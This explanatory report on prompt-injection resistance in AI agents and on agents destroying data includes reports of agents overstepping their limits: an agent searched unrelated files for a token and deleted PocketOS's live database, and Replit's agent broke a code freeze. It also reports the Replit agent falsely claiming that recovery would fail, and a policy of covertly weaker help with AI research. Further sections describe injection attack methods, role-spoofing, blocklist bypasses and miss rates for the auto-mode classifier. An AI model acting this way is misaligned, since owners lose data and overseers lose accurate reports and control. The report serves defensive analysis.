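Most of the improvement in coding and computer use came from the model itself. In the browser, almost a third of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded without auto mode, and almost none succeeded with it. The zero for Opus 5 therefore reflects auto mode as much as the model. If the 129 scenarios tested were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, up to about 2.3 percent of such situations could still be vulnerable, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

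The success rate per attempt does not show how many scenarios an attacker can beat. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent). All of these successes came in a single scenario, where the attacker succeeded about once in every 13 attempts. If they had been scattered at random over the 14 scenarios, the attacker would have beaten about nine scenarios on average.

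More capable models weren't always safer. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 followed the planted instructions in 29.7 percent of browser attacks, while Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did so in only 0.93 percent. In computer use, Sonnet 5 did worse, at 2.25 percent compared with 0.82 percent for Mythos 5.

Anthropic also tested models from several companies on 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on many models. The attacks succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2 percent of single attempts and 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, had a 15-attempt attack success rate of 16.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 3.1 percent on one attempt and 20.0 percent within 15, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 models,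 Terra and Luna, had 15-attempt rates of 30.4 and 43.9 percent.

These comparisons come from a company testing its competitors, and the conditions weren't identical. Anthropic switched off its own safeguards but used the other companies' public services, which may have had safeguards in place. That should have favoured the competitors, so it can't explain the Claude models' lead. The choice of attacks also affects the results. Anthropic says its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the rest, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes a test with Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained against Claude models and so may be less effective against others.

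OpenAI and Google have published less data that outsiders can compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has one section on injection, which reports the share of known attacks that failed against the connectors linking the model to other services, without separate results for coding, browsing and computer use. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that training has made Gemini significantly better at ignoring planted instructions, but gives no rates. The March competition offers some support for this claim. When Gray Swan replayed the competition's successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

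Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the weakness to text that users paste into their own messages. When an owner pastes in a stranger's email and asks for a summary, the email arrives under the "user" label, so a model that has learned to distrust tool results gets no warning from the label. Anthropic's developer guide also lists pasted text among the differences between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.

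Anthropic's most capable public model in late 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its main safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They address a different problem from injection, where the user is the victim. The earlier Fable 5 had a rate of 2.8 percent within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan attacks, close to Opus 5's.

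### Training on attacks

Developers make models more resistant partly by collecting attacks that work and training the models to ignore them. This can be very effective against a fixed set of attacks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to recall its original goal and point out any planted instructions before acting, which cut the attack success rate from 16.97 to 1.05 percent. Giving the untrained model the same advice in its instructions lowered the rate only to 14.75 percent.

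In November 2026, several reports said that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack. The finding comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*. They used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models trained by trial and error to write injections. Each attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282.

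He and colleagues then trained copies of each model on one collection or the other. They tested the results on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that the models hadn't met, two of which could revise their text for around 250 attempts. The number of tasks on which the most successful kind of attack hijacked the agent was:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
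|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, trial and error | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying good examples | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large, and the others are just one or two tasks. For Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of using more attacks. The collections also came from different attackers, so they differed in more than size. A cleaner experiment would train one model on all of a collection and another on a random part of it.

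The comparison was between two trained agents, and training probably helped both, though the headlines could also suggest that it did harm. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B on them.

He and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. An automated attacker is rewarded for every success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is finished, it repeats the trick across tasks. Both attackers had an incentive to vary their text, but changing the wording was enough to satisfy it. RL-Hammer sometimes only changed capital letters or added irrelevant sentences. A model trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist only a few tricks.

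To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent and then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. Another model graded, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from an outside collection. If an attacker kept finding new strategies, its score should have risen during training. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine stages.

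Their own attacker, PIPETTE, earns an additional reward of

s × (1 − e),

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and e is how well the strategies already on the list explain it. A successful attack that uses a familiar trick earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE's score on Qwen3-4B rose to about 0.60. Agents trained on its attacks, with a training method that also taught them to check each action against the user's request, gave in to fewer than half a percent of ready-made attacks on average. Attackers that could revise their text still beat up to 10 percent of the 40 tasks.

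Training against injection can also make an agent less useful. An agent that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious sentence is safe from injection, but it leaves the user's task unfinished. Llama-8B completed 40 percent of ordinary tasks before training and only about 16 percent after learning to copy good examples. PIPETTE avoided this decline with Qwen3-4B, which completed 62 percent of ordinary tasks before training and 65 percent after. The method scored individual words of the agent's output as well as the final result, so the agent could learn which steps served the attacker and which served the user.

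### Is prompt injection unsolvable?

Schneier and Raghavan called prompt injection "unsolvable" in January. If they meant that models can't become much more resistant without a fundamental advance, the results since then are strong evidence against their claim. Between May and July, attacks on Anthropic's Opus models became about a tenth as likely to succeed in three settings, with no published change in the basic design of language models. Schneier acknowledged the progress in the title of a post, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* went further, though it noted that the zero percent attack success rate depends on auto mode.

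A low attack success rate on a fixed test doesn't establish that the problem is solved, because attackers adapt to defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Attacker Moves Second* with attacks tailored to each defence. According to *Bad Memory*, these attacks got past 12 published defences more than 90 percent of the time. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the attack success rate originally reported for some of those defences was zero.

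System cards contain a similar case. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test of February 2026. By July, Gray Swan's attacker was succeeding against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. A harder test is the more likely explanation, though Opus 4.8 may have been weaker in some respects.

The July results for Opus 5 may age in the same way. The automated attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, so it hadn't fully adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic had invited people to attack its previous models directly, but its equivalent programme for Opus 5 wasn't ready when the card came out. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reports that in August the programmer Simon Willison wrote about an injection that got past auto mode in Claude Code about 80 percent of the time.

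The role-spoofing experiments by Edelman and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the low rates. Opus 5 obeyed more than 95 percent of the harmless-looking requests disguised as a user's message. Developers can block a disguise once they know about it, but the result suggests that Opus 5 resists the attacks in Gray Swan's collection partly by recognising them. It also suggests that an attacker with a new disguise could succeed far more often than 0.2 percent of the time.

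On the other hand, Anthropic's tests are harsher than ordinary use in some ways. The test attacker can practise on the exact scenario and try hundreds of times. A real attacker seldom knows which tools an agent has, and repeated failures may alert the defenders.

Willison argues that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is practically worthless in security, since an attacker only needs to find one that works. That is right for a valuable target and a persistent attacker, but less convincing for an ordinary user who mostly faces crude, untargeted attacks, since stopping 99 percent of those removes most of the expected loss.

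The risk depends heavily on the attacker, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent reads 100 outside documents a day and one in 10,000 contains a competent attack. The agent will meet three or four attacks a year. If each has a 0.2 percent chance of success, attackers will hijack the agent about once in 137 years. Across a million such agents, that is around 7,300 hijackings a year, which is a serious problem for the developer even though the risk to each user is small. If somebody then finds a disguise that works 95 percent of the time and other attackers copy it, the rate rises to about 3.5 million a year until the developer blocks the disguise.

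OpenAI said in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved, and Gavish, who works on security at Google, describes a continuing cycle of finding new attacks and retraining the defences. On this view, injection resembles fraud or computer viruses, which nobody expects to eliminate but most people can live with at a low enough rate. The comparison holds only while developers find new attacks quickly, because an attack that works on one copy of a model will usually work on every copy, and some of the resulting emails and payments can't be undone.

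## Destructive actions in real use and in tests

The best-known cases of agents destroying data involved no attacker. The agent was usually doing routine work for its owner, and most of what outsiders know about each case comes from the owner.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The database held reservations for PocketOS's customers and was on servers belonging to Railway, a cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion step by step in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

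1. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway's servers. This was the model's fault, since nobody had asked for a deletion. A question to the user would have stopped it.
2. To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that lets a program prove it has permission. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. The model was wrong to use a credential that nobody had given it for this job, but PocketOS had also left the token where the agent could read it.
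3. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account, including storage. If the token had worked only for domains, Railway's server would have refused the request.
4. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. It could have checked first whether the live system used the same volume.
5. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway's server carried it out at once. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but requests from programs took effect immediately. The same delay for programs would have made the mistake reversible.
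6. The backups went with the database, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest backup that Crane could still reach was three months old. A recent copy with another provider would have limited the loss to a few hours' work.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

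On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Railway confirmed this in an email quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps additional backups at another site in case of a disaster, even for customers who haven't set up any. Crane wrote the long account before the recovery, and the reservations it describes as "gone" were missing for about three days. The rental businesses were disrupted, but they seem to have permanently lost little or no data.

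Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control of the account. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project, but admits that the process for creating them steered people towards the broadest kind. Even a narrower token might not have helped, because the limits Abdelwahab describes concern where a token works. A token for managing domains in the live system might still have been able to delete that system's storage.

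The storage design was dangerous even without an agent. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume and lost a production database. The customer's request for help, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Railway changed the command only after the PocketOS case and now delays all such deletions by 48 hours.

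The agent differed most from a human employee in the first two steps. A person can easily pick the wrong volume from a list, but few employees who met a credential error in a test system would search unrelated files for a password and use it to delete a disk. Yang, Bu and colleagues found a milder form of this behavior in their experiments, where agents turned to more powerful tools after an ordinary one failed.

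### A broken freeze and a lost folder

An earlier case involved Replit, whose agent builds software for people who may not be able to program. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune reports, from Lemkin's posts, that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any change to the live system. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he tried it and got the data back.

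The agent may also have invented data. According to Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI*, it made up 4,000 user records, and Lemkin had told it eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The claim about invented records is less certain than the deletion, because Galileo is a vendor writing about the kind of safeguard it recommends and Fortune's report doesn't mention the records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a planning-only mode for the agent.

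In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest description. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of the project. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own to clear out the old copy first.

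The old copy of the project contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere on the disk appear to be inside another one. The agent's script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the original project and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old copy. The script also damaged the project's Git folder, which holds the history of earlier versions, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine.

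This mistake differed from the one at PocketOS. The developer wanted the old copy replaced, so deleting it was reasonable, and the agent seems to have been wrong only about where the folders linked. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to change only the copy, which it was apparently trying to do. Human programmers make the same error with links between folders, and a trial run that listed the files without deleting them would have exposed it. The script deleted more than 450 files a second, too fast for someone watching to stop it in time.

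The developer's account is the only evidence for the September case. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* says the developer has deleted the original Reddit post, and Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported a smaller loss in November. He had asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted a year of notes on constitutional law and the syllabus for the current term, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions. This, too, is the user's own account, and Cross points out that nobody has disclosed which Claude model was involved or how it had access to the files. Without those details,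 outsiders can't tell whether the model misunderstood the request, made a scripting error like the one in September, or ran into a fault in the software around it.

The owners could recover their data only from copies that the agent hadn't destroyed. PocketOS, Lemkin and Baude all recovered theirs, but the developer in the September case apparently didn't.

### Apologies

In three of these cases the agent apologised, and the apologies attracted press attention. PocketOS's agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given". Replit's agent described itself as "panicking" when its database queries came back empty. Claude told Baude that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". Crane calls the PocketOS statement a confession and treats it as proof that the agent knew its rules and broke them.

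An agent's apology for a destructive action is weak evidence of what caused it. When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model writes an answer from the text in its context window, which includes the record of the action and a message from an upset user. It has no separate memory of making the decision. If the harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning, the model can reread it. Otherwise, it has to infer a motive from its own tool calls. "Panic" and "carelessness" are common explanations in human apologies, so a model trained on human text is likely to produce them regardless of what caused the action.

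Breunig (2026) adds in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that models almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision. Anyone can check this by praising an agent's work in one session and pretending to be furious about the same work in another.

This tendency makes an apology uninformative, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose that an investigator thinks there is an even chance that carelessness caused a deletion. The odds after reading the apology are

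odds after = odds before × P(apology | careless) / P(apology | not careless).

Suppose an agent apologises 98 percent of the time when it has been careless and 95 percent of the time when it hasn't. The ratio of these rates is 1.03, so an apology should raise an investigator's estimate of the chance that the agent was careless from 50 percent to only 50.8 percent. The ratio will be close to one for any agent that apologises to nearly everybody.

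The details of the PocketOS statement also fit the events less well than its tone suggests. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requests them, but deleting a cloud volume isn't a Git command. The agent applied the rule to its own case afterwards, reasoning that deleting a database is even worse. That is a sensible reading of what the rule's writer would have wanted, but the statement doesn't establish that the model had read the rule that way before it acted, or had considered it at all. The agent also quoted a ban on guessing, which fits the events better.

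Some parts of such statements are still useful because investigators can check them. The agent said that it hadn't read Railway's documentation before sending the command, which investigators could check against a log of its tool calls. It also said that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging, which they couldn't verify from the log. Breunig recommends asking a model why it did something, since the answer may point to a forgotten remark hundreds of lines earlier, but treats the answer as a lead to investigate. After the Replit agent made a false statement about recovery, Lemkin told Fortune that next time they would challenge what it said.

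According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as Breunig quotes it, researchers asked Mythos 5.2 about the document that sets out its intended values. The model endorsed the document, but every response included the caveat that the endorsement shouldn't be trusted because the model had been trained on it. Some of its answers about its own welfare repeated, almost word for word, text available on the internet.

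Users can also read too much intent into an agent's actions. In November 2026, several people claimed that Claude was silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects. They had some reason to suspect this, because Anthropic had earlier designed Fable 5 to give weaker help with some AI research without telling the user, a policy it later withdrew. But Breunig found only screenshots and second-hand stories, not full records that others could examine or rerun.

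Breunig's own experience suggests a more ordinary explanation. During some machine-learning experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change many settings in the next run without saying so. Instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. Developers train models to make such choices on their own, partly because users complain when an agent checks in too often. A user who dislikes those choices may see them as incompetence or malice.

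### Counting incidents

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS case as one in which an agent "reportedly" deleted a database. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, describes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". It doesn't mention that Railway restored the data, so a tally of losses based on the entry would include one that was probably temporary.

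Collections like these are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and a detailed entry can help an engineer see how. One well-documented case is enough reason to guard against an agent searching for somebody else's token, even though a Railway customer might have doubted before April that an agent would do this.

They can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. If n is the number of agent runs in a period, p is the chance that a run destroys something, and r is the share of such cases that someone reports publicly, then

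expected number of reports = n × p × r.

Reports of destructive actions by agents could double from one year to the next without agents becoming more dangerous. If people ran agents three times as often and reported the same share of cases, the chance of destruction per run would have fallen by a third. If the number of runs stayed the same and journalists reported twice the share of cases, the chance would not have changed. Reports would also double if agents became twice as destructive and nothing else changed, so the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

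The share of cases that become public probably varies widely with the circumstances. A deletion is more likely to make the news if the victim has an audience, the loss is large and the agent's apology is quotable. People have less reason to publicise a deletion they reversed in a minute, and some companies would rather not tell their customers about a deletion. Emily, the user whose agent archived a few threads without permission, would not have appeared in a database of incidents.

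Several articles can also rest on one developer's account, as TechRadar's, SC Media UK's and Antipov's do for the 48,000 deleted files. TechRadar's headline said that Claude Code had "allegedly" deleted them, but SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of TechRadar's article, presents the deletion as fact. SC Media UK also mentions that the agent had successfully completed most of its other tasks for that developer, the sort of detail that a list of incidents leaves out.

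Crane lists earlier cases to support the charge that Cursor is unsafe. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted to a critical bug in the feature that was supposed to enforce such limits. The admission is strong evidence of a fault in the harness at the time. But readers can't tell from a list of failures alone how often the tool fails, because with enough users, a tool that failed once in a million sessions would produce much the same list as one that failed once in a thousand.

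Comparisons between agents and people are also missing. Reporters around the world covered the PocketOS deletion, while the other Railway customer's deletion eleven days earlier appears in a support thread. To find out whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace, someone would have to record every deletion by agents and by people doing similar tasks with similar access.

### Destructive actions in tests

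Laboratory tests solve part of this problem because the experimenters know how many runs there were. They can also give different models the same task and repeat it under changed conditions. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm far more often than Mythos 5.1. Both had the same software and the same incentive to do harm, so the difference must have come from the models. A fall in news reports of such harm, by contrast, could have many causes.

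The rates of destructive actions measured in tests don't carry over to ordinary use. Experimenters have to make destructive actions tempting, or they would need an enormous number of runs to see any. If one ordinary session in 100,000 ended in a destructive action, a test of 1,000 ordinary sessions would have about a 99 percent chance of finding none. Destructive actions are more frequent in a test full of obstacles and shortcuts, but the rate depends on how many obstacles the designers included. A model may also behave differently if it can distinguish the test from real use.

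Tests can also help explain why an agent acted, which an agent's apology can't. An investigator with the full record of the PocketOS session could change what the agent saw and rerun the session from just before the deletion, as Anthropic's investigators did with their own incidents. One set of reruns could include a tool result showing that the volume held the live database, and another could include project rules that explicitly forbid the agent from ever deleting a volume. If the first change stopped the deletions, a false belief was probably responsible. If only the second did, the agent had probably not understood that the limit applied. If it kept deleting the volume despite both changes, it was putting the task ahead of the rule.

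### Acting against a rule the model recognises

Anthropic's researchers found that while Mythos 5 was taking some destructive actions, its internal activity represented those actions as transgressive.

Overconfidence and lost context don't explain such cases well. An overconfident agent deletes a database because it mistakenly treats the deletion as safe, and an agent that has lost context no longer has its owner's instruction forbidding the deletion. The right information would presumably stop both. But if the model already registers an action as forbidden, repeating this may change little.

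However, a model could represent deletion as transgressive simply because people often describe it that way, just as a reader of a crime novel recognises a theft without deciding to steal. The sign might also reflect risk in general rather than the breaking of a particular rule. Information that researchers can read from a model's internal activity doesn't necessarily influence what the model does, as Yu, Xing and colleagues found for role labels. A stronger test would weaken or strengthen the sign of transgression and measure whether the model then takes fewer or more destructive actions.

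In Anthropic's reruns of its cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 often had a correct belief about the situation available, but it had little effect on what they did.

The rule for weighing an action's likely benefit against its likely loss, pB > (1 − p)L, helps to separate misjudging a risk from disregarding it. Suppose that an agent estimates its chance of success, p, correctly but gives the owner's loss, L, only a fraction w of its proper weight. It then acts when

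pB > w(1 − p)L.

Suppose an agent acts whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss multiplied by a weight w. With a 22 percent chance of success (p), a benefit of 1 and a loss of 2, it would still act if w were below about 0.14. Better calibration would correct the agent's estimate of p but would not change w. No experiment has shown that models calculate this way, but an agent following this rule could fully understand a risk and still take it.

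Training that rewards finished tasks and rarely penalises damage could produce a low w without anybody intending it. Consistent with this, Anthropic's September assessment attributed the behaviour in its incidents partly to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Schneier and Raghavan come closest to this explanation in saying that models are too eager to please, but their account mostly concerns models that misjudge a situation or obey the wrong person. An agent that understands the situation and its owner's rule, but breaks the rule to complete the owner's task, is a different problem.

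The weight a model gives a rule seems to depend on who states it and how clearly. Opus 4.7 always stopped for a firm message from its operator but only sometimes for a notice from its target.

The deletions described earlier probably had different causes. The September deletion looks like the result of a factual error about where some folders led. The Replit agent broke an explicit freeze, but outsiders can't tell whether the freeze had dropped out of its context window or the agent overrode it. PocketOS's agent may have combined two faults. It reported guessing wrongly about the volume, which would be overconfidence, but it had already searched unrelated files to find a token for a deletion that nobody wanted. Correct information about the volume might have saved the database, but the agent would still have been using a token that wasn't meant for it.

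## Limits set outside the model

An access token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whether the agent was overconfident, had lost an instruction or was obeying a stranger. Such limits work even when the model's judgment fails. But they allow or block whole kinds of action, so they can't stop an agent from taking a permitted action at the wrong time.

### Narrow credentials and sandboxes

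An operator can limit both what a credential allows and how long it lasts. When a task begins, the harness might request a token that permits only reading and archiving email and expires after one hour. The mail server checks every call against the token and refuses any that the token doesn't permit. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a system called PORTICO that withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. The token that PocketOS's agent found would have been harmless if it had expired when the job it was made for ended.

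A sandbox restricts the machine the agent runs on. It usually holds copies of the files the agent needs, so a mistaken deletion destroys only a copy, and it often has no internet connection, so stolen data can't be sent out. The extra computing is modest. Rashidi reports that one design, IsolateGPT, added less than 30 percent overhead on most of the queries tested. Upkeep is more of a burden. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

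Many operators set limits with a list of forbidden commands, which is a weak method. In one study that Rashidi covers, researchers used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and ran each attempt in a sandbox to see if it worked. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. For example, a list that forbids the usual delete command may still allow a short script that deletes the same files. A list of permitted commands is safer because it blocks anything its author forgot, though this also blocks useful work when the agent needs a forgotten command.

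The software that enforces the limits can also have bugs. Rashidi confirmed two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, that let a malicious project run code or steal keys before the user agreed to trust it. At the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

Even a perfect sandbox does not prevent overeager actions that the agent's permissions allow. Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in the survey addressed such actions.

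### Approval by the user

The harness can instead stop before each risky call, show the user the command and wait for approval or rejection. This works only if the user reads the command, but in principle it covers every fault described in this report, including overeager actions, because the user knows what they meant.

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve without reading. To test whether they do, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session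 and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so someone protecting a live database might do better. Anthropic also published the study to support a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, the result would have to be wrong by a very large factor for approving individual commands to seem like a strong defence.

People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of them may prefer a different approach, but they must be reading the plans to have a preference. An operator will probably get more protection from requiring approval for a few important decisions than for every command.

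People also turn off permission prompts when they are asked constantly. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had either run it in the mode that bypasses permissions or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. A setting that asked less often might have protected these users better, because they might have left it on.

### Screening by a second model

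In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team users of Claude Code. It replaces most prompts with an automatic check, which works as follows:

1. A probe scans each tool result for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context window.
2. The agent writes a tool call. Calls that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run immediately.
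3. Other calls go to a classifier, which is a second language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. A hostile web page therefore can't address the classifier directly, and the agent can't argue for its own action.
4. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the call, it looks again and reasons about the call before deciding.
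5. When it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes. In one of its examples, an agent gets a login error and starts searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as PocketOS's agent did.

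Measured error rates depend heavily on the test. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* on besthub.dev summarises the hardest test in the table below, an experiment on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The other tests come from Anthropic, and one of them uses attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
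| Anthropic employees' real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | not measured |
| The command shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | not measured |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | not measured |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The 17 percent miss rate comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. It also reflects Anthropic's decision to accept more misses to make long jobs practical. The quick first check alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. In a job with 500 tool calls, that would mean about 42 wrongful blocks, compared with two after the second check.

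In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier, like the agent, has difficulty working out what the user has authorized, and the ambiguous tasks were designed to exploit this by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In that experiment, 93 of the 253 actions fell outside the group that auto mode sends to its classifier. Among the rest, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions.

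Auto mode still did far better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding an inattentive reviewer after the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Screening can also stop injections, though it's hard to separate its effect from the model's own resistance. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the success rate was only 0.09 percent without auto mode. A similar screening mode made a clearer difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reducing the rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. Still, the injection that Willison described in August usually got past auto mode.

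Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its results suggest that this will help only if reviews are rare enough for people to read the changes.

### Delays, snapshots and separate backups

Reversing an action requires no judgment from the model. A service can delay a deletion, as Railway now does for 48 hours. A harness can take a snapshot (a saved copy of the files and settings) before the agent runs a command. An owner can keep a backup with another provider. If somebody notices the mistake while a good copy still exists, they can restore it.

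If d is the chance of noticing in time, r the cost of restoring the data and L the cost of losing it for good, the expected cost of a wrong deletion is

d·r + (1 − d)·L.

Suppose that restoring a database costs $50 and losing it costs $100,000. A wrong deletion then costs about $1,050 on average if there is a 99 percent chance that someone notices in time to restore the data, and about $50,000 if the chance is 50 percent. The delay before a deletion becomes permanent therefore has to match how often people use the data. A car-rental firm notices missing bookings the next morning, so 48 hours is plenty. A professor may not open last year's lecture notes until next term, so the notes need a backup that keeps old versions for months.

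The copy also has to be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach, unlike PocketOS's ordinary backups.

Snapshots used to be too slow to take at every step, but Rashidi describes a system called DeltaBox that saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, so saving or restoring takes less than a hundredth of a second. Snapshots still take up storage, and restoring one discards any good work done since it was taken, which on a shared system may include other people's work.

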